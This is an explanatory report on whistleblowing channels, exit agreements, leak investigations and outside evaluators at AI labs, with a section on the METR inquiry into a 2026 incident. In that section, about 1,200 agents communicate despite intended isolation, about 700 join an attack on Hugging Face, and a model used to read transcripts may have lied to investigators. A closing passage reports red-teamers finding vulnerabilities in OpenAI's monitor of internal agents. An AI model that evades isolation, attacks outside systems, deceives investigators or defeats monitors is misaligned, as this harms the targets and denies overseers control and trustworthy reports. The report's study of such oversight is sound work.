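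An OpenAI employee who reports that a model was launched without a test can give her name or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it cannot access the data that would identify her, but it can send her questions through the line. The details of her report may still identify her. If only five people knew that the test was missing, and one of them is the manager who ran the launch, he has four suspects, and the access log for the test database may narrow them to one. She could protect herself by leaving out details, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report. Need-to-know rules increase the risk because fewer people have the information. An investigator can help by requesting the test records of every recent model, so that the request looks routine to the manager.

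The report can also fail because of who receives it. If the compliance officer's boss ordered the launch, the officer could miss a promotion for finding against it. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not explain how independent the compliance team is from the legal department, human resources and executives. Expert advisers can have a similar conflict, since the people who understand hacking tests best may be the ones who failed to run this one. AIWI also quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

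At Anthropic, reports about breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to AIWI. That officer also helps approve the company's risk assessments, so an employee who thinks an assessment is inadequate would be complaining to someone who helped approve it. However, the May 2025 version of the policy required a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board.

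After investigating a misconduct report, OpenAI's investigators discuss their findings with human resources and agree on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Only the policy's EU appendix requires the reporting employee's consent before the company reveals their identity beyond authorized staff. The compliance team may inform the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, or its Safety and Security Committee of a safety concern, but the employee cannot require it to do so.

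Even if OpenAI answers an employee's report on time, the answer may come too late because the model is already in use. If OpenAI treats the report as a safety concern, it promises only to tell her when the review has ended. The policy offers no appeal, so nobody inside the company has to reconsider, though she may go to a regulator at any time without telling OpenAI.

Thirty to 45 days after certain kinds of misconduct cases, OpenAI may ask the person who made the report whether they have faced retaliation. A manager could still retaliate after this check by giving that person a poor rating at the next performance review. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so the company would have to decide whether the rating was honest.

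### Comparing the labs' policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the main outside source on several labs' reporting policies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence for this edition until 3 June. Its information on Google and Meta comes partly from their survey answers, and for xAI it relied on answers from late 2025. In the table, "none found" means the institute, or AIWI in OpenAI's case, found no evidence, but a company may have internal arrangements it has not described.

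| Company | Published? | What staff can report | Anonymous reports | Route to the board | Protection promised | Contractors and former staff | Data on use and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Legal and policy breaches, and safety concerns | Yes, with replies | If the compliance team chooses | No retaliation for good-faith reports | Contractors everywhere, former staff under the EU terms | None found |
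| Anthropic | Only the policy on its safety framework | Breaches of that framework; unpublished policies cover other misconduct | Yes, with replies | No separate channel found in 2026 | No retaliation | Broad coverage, apparently including outside evaluators | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's code of conduct | Legal breaches and safety concerns | Unclear | Separate channel for reports about executives | No retaliation | Both | None found |
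| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy, but not the main policy | Legal and code breaches; a procedure for AI risks is in preparation | Yes, but replies unclear | None found | No retaliation | Both | None found |
| Microsoft | Named as an example of openness | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Named among companies that publish annual statistics |
| xAI | No | Some misconduct, and imminent threats to public safety | Unclear | None found | No retaliation | None found | None found |

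Anthropic's published policy is narrow, but its staff have other ways to raise safety problems. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Neither appears to be anonymous from the description.

Under Meta's planned procedure for AI risks, employees could report anonymously, but according to the Future of Life Institute, every report would go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others. This is a weakness because an employee who believed the Chief AI Officer had approved a dangerous launch would be sending him the evidence.

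Contractors may have fewer reporting channels in practice than a policy implies. According to one answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), contractors could not use some channels, such as speaking to a human resources representative, because these were only for current employees.

The lack of data makes all these promises hard to assess. If a lab of 3,000 people received no reports in a year, its staff might have had nothing to report, or they might not have known about the channel or trusted it. Outsiders could better tell which if the company published how many reports it received, how many were anonymous and what it did about them.

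### How outsiders grade the policies

For its index, the Future of Life Institute scored each reporting policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of them based on international standards for whistleblowing systems. It gave zero to any item on which it found no information, so the scores reflect disclosure as well as quality. Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. None of the five scored above zero on measuring how well its system works or on monitoring for retaliation for a year after a case, and only Google scored above zero on appeals.

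The order of the top three means little because small scoring errors could change it. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes such a service. It also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process in the same policy. If both scores are wrong, the errors cancel out, because each item is worth a quarter of a point in the overall average. Google received 10 for every AI-specific item but 9 for the category overall. A 10 for the category would raise its overall score to 5.8 and put it first. Errors this small could not explain the gap between these companies and xAI.

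OpenAI also received full marks for its deadlines, but it promises them only for reports of misconduct. An employee who reports an untested model as a safety concern would get much less than those marks suggest.

Comparisons over time are also doubtful. Meta scored 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and more than twice that in 2026. Some of the improvement is probably new disclosure about existing rules, because Meta answered the 2026 survey but was not among the companies whose answers appear in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

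A panel of independent experts then graded each company's governance, which includes its legal structure, its reporting policy and its past treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Not all seven panel members graded every subject, and each decided how much weight to give the different kinds of evidence. The institute considered Meta's policy scores reasonable but thought Meta had undermined its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

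*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for governance alone was 20%, but a company that copied the best commitment of any competitor on each point would have scored 75%, so most of the missing governance rules already exist at some AI company. The scores cover written commitments, not what companies do, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised or begun to revise their frameworks.

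### The campaign for publication and what insiders know

In summer 2025 a coalition led by AIWI asked AI companies to publish their reporting policies and, as a further step, data on how people used the channels and what happened afterwards. The launch post, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, said that staff and the public had to take it on trust that companies would handle concerns well. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

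OpenAI had already published its policy in October 2024, after public criticism of its non-disparagement agreements. AIWI later sent OpenAI its assessment of that three-page version, and found that the 2026 revision at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them, so the campaign may have contributed little to the changes. Anthropic published its policy after the campaign began, but California's new law on AI safety reporting may also have prompted it. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI had not committed to releasing statistics as of late 2025.

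Employees may not know about their company's reporting policy even when it is published. According to *Inside AI #8* from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the writer Alex Lawsen described in 2025 a conversation with an Anthropic employee who did not know about the company's anonymous channel. Lawsen argued that reporting should be a routine procedure that staff can follow under pressure, so that a report does not feel like an accusation. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. One employee's account is weak evidence about a whole company, and AIWI has an interest in showing that the channels need repair.

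AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University that could provide better evidence. It is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. AIWI says the questions cover what staff might want to report, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels staff know about. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not seem to have released the number of respondents or any results yet.

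People with a grievance may be more likely to take the survey, and the most frightened may stay away, so the results may not be representative. Respondents need not name their employer, so AIWI may be unable to tell whether most answers come from one company. To exclude impostors, it asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page but says elsewhere on it that it monitors metadata on how respondents complete the survey. This contradiction might deter cautious employees from taking part.

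To get a more representative picture of whether staff feel they can raise safety concerns without fear, a lab could survey all of them through an outside firm. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% should agree that they can. The result would be more convincing if the lab also published how many people declined to answer.

### Auditors who report to the board

An internal audit team checks whether the rest of the company follows its own rules. In a lab, the team could compare the tests the safety framework requires with the results on file, and find a missing hacking test without anyone having to report it. The team should report to the board, and the directors should decide the chief auditor's pay and dismissal. If the chief executive decided these, the auditors would have much the same conflict of interest as a compliance officer reviewing a launch their boss ordered.

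Few labs commit to involving internal auditors in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies they assessed a score of 0% on this criterion.

Audits usually rely on samples, which can miss rare failures. Suppose a lab makes 40 important deployments a year and skips a required test in two of them. Auditors who examine ten at random have about a 44% chance of including at least one of the two, which rises to about 76% if they examine 20. A tip from the engineer would be far more efficient, and the auditors could protect her by adding her case to the random ten. The manager could not then tell which of the 11 checks began with a complaint.

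Auditors also have to deal with self-censorship, where people hold back what they know because they fear the consequences. A tester might confirm that a test was run but not mention that it lasted an hour instead of a week. Auditors can reduce this by requesting raw logs and asking everyone the same specific questions, so that a direct answer doesn't look like a betrayal. The auditors' own reluctance is harder to remove because they work for the company, may own its shares and may hope to join another team later. Reporting to the board doesn't change this. Auditors also need access to secret projects, or they will mostly audit work that many colleagues can already see.

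### Confidential interviews and the 2024 review

In a third-party compliance review, an outside firm examines a lab's records and interviews its staff in confidence. The reviewers do not depend on the lab's executives for promotion, and they can combine several people's accounts before reporting them so that no single source stands out. These advantages depend on who hires the firm, what it may ask, and whether staff trust its promise of confidentiality.

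The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's board and finished in March 2024. OpenAI said the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review reportedly did not offer staff confidentiality, so anyone who gave evidence against Altman risked angering him and the many colleagues who had demanded his return.

The missing channel matters more for judging whether Altman had misled people about safety procedures than for the review's finding that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. WilmerHale could base that finding largely on the former directors and their messages. It needed employees more for the question about Altman, because some of the evidence might have been in conversations that nobody wrote down.

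Suppose ten employees each knew of a relevant incident. If each had a 5% chance of describing it under their own name, the firm would have about a 40% chance of hearing from at least one of them. If a confidential interview raised each person's chance to 50%, the firm would almost certainly hear from somebody. These figures are invented, but they show why silence in a review without confidentiality is weak evidence that nothing happened. They are not evidence that Altman did anything wrong, since the firm would also hear nothing if there had been no incidents.

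OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline along with the outcome of WilmerHale's review, and opened it in April as the Integrity Line. This was too late to help anyone who had wanted to reach WilmerHale during the review.

A better review would select many of its interviewees at random, so that being called in would not reveal a person's opinions. The firm would report to directors who had no part in the disputed decisions, and keep its notes where executives could not read them. Staff would also need to know who legally controls those notes. When a law firm works for a company, normally the company, not individual employees, can decide whether to waive the confidentiality of its lawyers' work. AIWI raises a related problem with OpenAI's policy, which does not rule out using that confidentiality to withhold discussions of a report if the person who made it later sues for retaliation.

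Confidentiality can be unfair to the accused, because an executive cannot easily answer an allegation without knowing who made it or when the incident happened. Reviewers can limit this unfairness by using interviews mainly to decide which records to request. If an employee says somebody skipped a test, reviewers can check the claim against the test database without naming her.

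## Contracts, shares and leak investigations

An employee may trust her company's reporting channel and still keep quiet because of a contract she has signed or shares she hopes to sell. She may also worry that investigators will mistake her for a leaker.

### What the agreements forbid

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person from sharing facts she learned at work. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her from criticising the company, even if she relies only on public information. Suppose the engineer who found no hacking test has left her lab. A confidentiality agreement would stop her from publishing the test database, but she could still write that the company's launches seem rushed, unless she had also signed a non-disparagement agreement.

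Staff usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. If a company wants a non-disparagement agreement, it often asks staff to sign one when they leave, typically in exchange for extra severance pay.

Facts and opinions are hard to separate in practice. If an engineer writes that launches seem rushed, a company lawyer could claim that she is hinting at confidential test dates. She might win in court, but she would have to pay for a lawyer first. Some agreements also forbid people to mention that they have signed them, so outsiders can't tell whether a silent former employee is content or legally barred from speaking.

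### What unsold shares put at risk

AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, which vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Employees of a public company can sell vested shares on the stock market, but those at a private company generally have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges and for which it may decide who can take part.

Suppose the engineer leaves with 10,000 vested shares. At the last tender offer's price of $300 each, they are worth $3 million on paper. She has $200,000 in savings. The company asks her to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

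- If she signs, she can sell the shares at the next tender offer for about $3 million before tax.
- If she refuses and the company cancels the shares, she loses all of it.
- If she refuses and the company lets her keep the shares but excludes her from tender offers, she can't spend any of the $3 million. If she sees a 50% chance of eventually selling at the same price on the stock market, and otherwise expects never to sell, the shares are worth $1.5 million to her on average, or less if she needs the money soon.

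The threat can work even if the company never carries it out. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company would cancel her shares, refusing to sign costs her $300,000 on average, more than all her savings.

An employee would have less to fear if she had already sold some shares. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). That total does not show how the money was divided, and a recent recruit may have sold nothing. Employees also lose their unvested shares if they resign or are dismissed. In December 2025, OpenAI ended a vesting restriction for new hires (Fortune, 2025), which presumably leaves them with less to lose in their first months.

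### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested shares.

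Daniel Kokotajlo had left that spring without signing, because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He believed this had cost him shares worth several times the rest of his family's wealth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could give his opinions of the company but not publish its confidential information.

Five days later Vox published company documents that showed how OpenAI had obtained the signatures. One letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested shares. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for another two weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". In return for the promise of silence, OpenAI offered only shares that the employee had already earned. A California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes,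 called the threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual".

One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him different documents, warning that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This is the third case in the engineer's example, where she keeps her shares but cannot sell them.

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But in April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's shares, which contained the 60-day rule. The documents also let the company cancel the vested shares of anyone it dismissed and decide who could join a tender offer. Altman's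 signature means he approved these clauses, though he may not have known about them, because chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the apparent contradiction.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company promised not to cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce the non-disparagement terms. Under that promise Kokotajlo should have kept his shares, although Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* said at the time that this was unclear.

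OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. People who negotiate their departures are probably more likely to have mutual agreements, so the exception may have kept some senior people silent.

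*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few former employees had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them from their non-disparagement agreements. The title refers to a notice some companies post saying they have never received a secret government warrant, which they remove if they receive one. A former employee could likewise announce that no non-disparagement agreement binds her. Readers could then wonder whether colleagues who make no announcement are bound by one, though some may just dislike publicity.

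OpenAI made clearer promises about cancelling shares than about selling them. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. In a July 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, the five senators who had asked about compute also asked OpenAI to give up any power to punish critics by blocking their share sales. OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, but on share sales it repeated only that it had never cancelled vested shares. That answer would have done little to reassure the engineer in the third case, because she could keep her shares and still be blocked from selling them.

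### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. The letter asked the commission to act on a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements. The law firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

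- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- They had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

If the allegation about consent is accurate, current staff who wanted to report OpenAI to the government would first have had to tell the company. This would have been an especially strong deterrent. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, make the company inform its staff of their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. The lawyers represent the people who complained, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on their claims.

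OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to go to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency", according to Press Herald (2024). It said it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents. The May reversal followed the press reports within days and came before the complaint, so the complaint cannot have caused it.

Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman asking for copies of the new agreements and the number of employees who had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. That number would have helped show whether OpenAI had used the consent rule or merely left it in its contracts. His staff had already asked for records twice in July, and by 1 August the company had not provided the agreements.

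More than two years later, there appears to be no public record of an SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements. The commission often investigates without announcing it, so this does not mean it found nothing wrong. It was still enforcing the rule in May 2026, when it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

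Much less is known about other labs' contracts. In 2024 an outside critic, citing private information, claimed that Anthropic had offered at least one employee money for a secret promise never to criticise it. He knew of no case in which the company had withheld vested shares. Anthropic promised in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. Meta has enforced at least one non-disparagement agreement. Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have published their exit terms.

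### How a lab looks for a leaker

Leaks from OpenAI multiplied after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. By mid-January the company was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", whose duties included "analyzing anomalous activities", according to Futurism.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner disputes the charge. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays his account that he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three researchers outside the company. Izmailov does not appear to have given his side in public.

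OpenAI's account and Aschenbrenner's could both be accurate, since sharing a harmless document may still break a confidentiality rule. They disagree about how serious the sharing was, and perhaps about why OpenAI fired him. Aschenbrenner had complained about OpenAI's security in 2023, and former colleagues later claimed that the company had fired someone, apparently him, partly for raising such concerns. If OpenAI usually only warned less critical employees who shared similar documents, his complaints probably contributed to his firing.

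OpenAI has since automated some of this work. In February 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarized a report by The Information that cited one person familiar with the matter. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It finds the files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 the company also asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones.

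A list of people with access is most useful to investigators when it is short. Suppose an article contains two facts about an unreleased model. One was in a document that 300 employees could open and the other was in a channel that 40 could read, but only eight people could see both. If the source was one of those eight and there is no other evidence, the probability is one in eight for each of them.

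Suppose that one of the eight had objected to the model's design in the channel, and that the investigators consider a critic three times as likely to leak as anyone else. The chance that she is the leaker rises to three in ten, which makes her the main suspect, although she is probably innocent. If 800 people could have seen both facts, the same assumption would put her chance at about 0.4%, and the investigators would need better evidence before they questioned her.

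Investigators can find an honest objector more easily than a careful leaker. The objector asks for access, quotes the document and signs her criticism, while someone who plans to leak has good reason to stay quiet. The document's access list may not include the leaker if he heard the information over lunch. Colleagues who see an objector questioned may decide it is safer not to open the document at all.

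The same search could expose people who have leaked nothing. If a manager gave the tool an anonymous internal complaint instead of a news article, it could list the few employees who knew the details. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but an employee deciding whether to file a complaint cannot easily rule it out.

### Publication review

Many labs require researchers to get approval before publishing. The review can catch trade secrets, but a company can also use it to delay or soften results it dislikes. Researchers who expect a refusal may choose another subject, even if no one threatens them.

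In 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing findings on the economic harm AI might do. Four sources said at least two members of its economic research team had left in frustration. One was Tom Cunningham, who later joined METR. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, he wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was moving away from real research and acting as the company's propaganda arm.

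Soon after Cunningham left, Kwon wrote on Slack that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects". He argued that the company is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world". Because OpenAI puts AI into the world, he wrote, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

One could read Kwon's memo as a request to publish a bad finding together with a proposed remedy, or as a reason to withhold the finding until there is one. The second reading would be a serious restriction, since a researcher who measures job losses may not know how to prevent them. Nobody has published the withheld results, so it is impossible to judge their importance.

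The team's position in the company gives Cunningham's complaint some support. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for damage control. Under Chatterji, the team has published favourable results, such as an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That estimate may well be right, but readers cannot know whether the team also had less favourable results. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also complained about publishing limits when he left in 2024, but his explanation was less sinister. He said so many people scrutinised OpenAI's output that it had become hard to publish on everything he cared about.

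### What labs could narrow

The companies have a good case for confidentiality, since a lab cannot take back a model design once a rival has learned it. Employees also cannot always tell which details matter to a competitor, so a lab may reasonably want them to ask before sharing anything. OpenAI argued in a statement of 9 October 2026 that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It said it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

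This argument supports confidentiality agreements much better than it does non-disparagement agreements. The opinion that a company is careless contains no trade secret, and if a former employee backs it up with secret facts, the confidentiality agreement already covers those facts. A lab could therefore drop non-disparagement terms without giving a rival anything useful. It would lose some protection from unfair criticism, though it could still answer the critic or sue over false statements of fact. It could also keep its confidentiality agreements and add a clear exception that allows reports to government agencies without the company's consent.

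A private company has ordinary reasons to control who buys its stock, but they don't depend on what the seller has said about the company. It could promise in writing to let former employees join every tender offer on the same terms as current staff. If a former employee stole a secret, the company could still sue, but it would have to prove the theft before taking the person's money.

Leak investigations are harder to narrow, because a lab that cannot trace leaks will probably restrict access even more. But the lab could require approval from someone outside the security team for each search of employees' messages, keep a record of searches that the board's auditors can inspect, and forbid searches to find out who wrote an internal complaint. It could also require investigators to have more evidence than a name on an access list before they punish anyone.

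Publication reviewers could cut only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. An estimate of how many jobs AI will replace would rarely contain any of these. The lab could give reviewers two weeks and ask them to explain each cut in writing, so that a researcher could tell whether they had removed something because it was secret or because it would embarrass the lab.

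## Outside evaluators and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A lab pays its compliance officers and internal auditors and decides whether to promote them, while outside evaluators work for somebody else. In the missing hacking test example, the engineer could open the test database but may not have known where the lab recorded exceptions. If the lab gave an outside evaluator both sets of records, the evaluator could probably find out within an hour whether anybody had approved the gap. He could also question the testers without revealing who had told him about it, and write up the answer without worrying about his next performance review.

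Evaluators still depend on the lab, which can refuse to invite them back. They also depend on its employees, because a handful of visitors can't read everything a company of thousands produces and need somebody to tell them where to look. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 therefore matters to evaluators as well as staff. Two of the three had worked on an investigation that OpenAI had opened to outsiders.

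### The terms of access

An access agreement has to specify which records the evaluators may read, which employees they may question and who can change their report. If the lab picks the records, it can leave out embarrassing ones or miss relevant ones by searching for the wrong thing. A manager who picks the interviewees will probably choose people who agree with him. A lab with the right to redact the report can delete passages, and a lab with the right to approve it can also withhold the whole report until the evaluator softens a conclusion.

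The terms varied a good deal in 2026, even for the same evaluator.

| Assessment | What the evaluators could see | What the lab could change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | The whole post needed OpenAI's approval |
| The Hugging Face incident, July and August | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request | Any non-public information except the outline of the terms |
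| OpenAI's monitoring system, published in October | The system that watches its internal agents | OpenAI redacted some findings |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | A few categories, including some details of model architecture |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed, published in November | Confidential evidence, most of the best of it unpublished | Any non-public information |

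The June terms gave the weakest publication rights. METR (2026) tested the model under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it wrote. METR could examine the model's behaviour itself, but it presumably had to rely largely on OpenAI's own answers about the company's practices.

Money matters less for METR than permission to enter AI labs, which donors can't provide. METR did not take payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, and its *Updates* page mentions about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026.

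Labs do have a reason to be careful about granting outside evaluators access, since confidential information can leak or be stolen from any organisation that holds it. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

Before the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

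On 28 July, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reported that these would examine what "motives" had driven the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. OpenAI agreed terms for an inquiry the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms and the inquiry's findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, took part as a contractor to METR.

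The investigators could answer seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether the agents tried to conceal it. OpenAI added one of the seven, which asked whether the test's design had contributed. The agreement excluded several topics from METR's proposal, including whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI limited the period covered to 26 June to 13 July, although it had itself described related behaviour since May and further trouble after 13 July. An employee could have told the investigators that the safeguards were to blame, but the investigators had agreed not to pursue that subject.

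The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and had substantially expanded and revised their report.

Wijk and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had left out the agents behind a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no matching transcript. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. The messages also came from OpenAI, so the check could not detect communication missing from both sets of records. But it is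 much better than taking the company's word, and other evaluators could copy it.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The investigators asked to speak to people who were investigating the incident, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. These researchers were well placed to explain how the data had been collected, but they may not have known whether anyone had warned of the danger beforehand.

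There was also far too much material for the investigators to read themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

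OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the agreement. The authors said they marked every place where it had removed something important to their conclusions, such as some context about how the main model was trained and used. They also changed some emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, and readers can't judge those edits without the earlier draft. The inquiry is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI's managers had been careless.

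### Anthropic's "employee-like access"

In September Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

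Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

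UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may describe the nature of a redaction and say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared METR's position to that of bank supervisors who work permanently inside the largest banks.

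These terms avoid several weaknesses of the Hugging Face inquiry. A METR researcher who can browse internal tools may find records she would not have known to request. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who study alignment risks, so an engineer with a worry can raise it with the team in person.

Anthropic asked staff not to share some categories of information with METR, including model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks, Hindustan Times reported. An evaluator would badly need to know if a new architecture hid a model's reasoning, but it is unclear whether an Anthropic employee could tell METR this without revealing the design.

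Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had a much wider right to redact this assessment, covering any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The work may have begun under an earlier agreement, but that is a guess.

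The redactions matter more than usual because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain about it. When the evidence is clear, readers lose little by trusting an honest evaluator's summary. Here, another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same figures, but only Anthropic's employees are in a position to examine them.

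### OpenAI's monitoring pilot

OpenAI's pilot was narrower. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its internal agents. METR announced on 22 October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI redacted some of the findings, according to METR.

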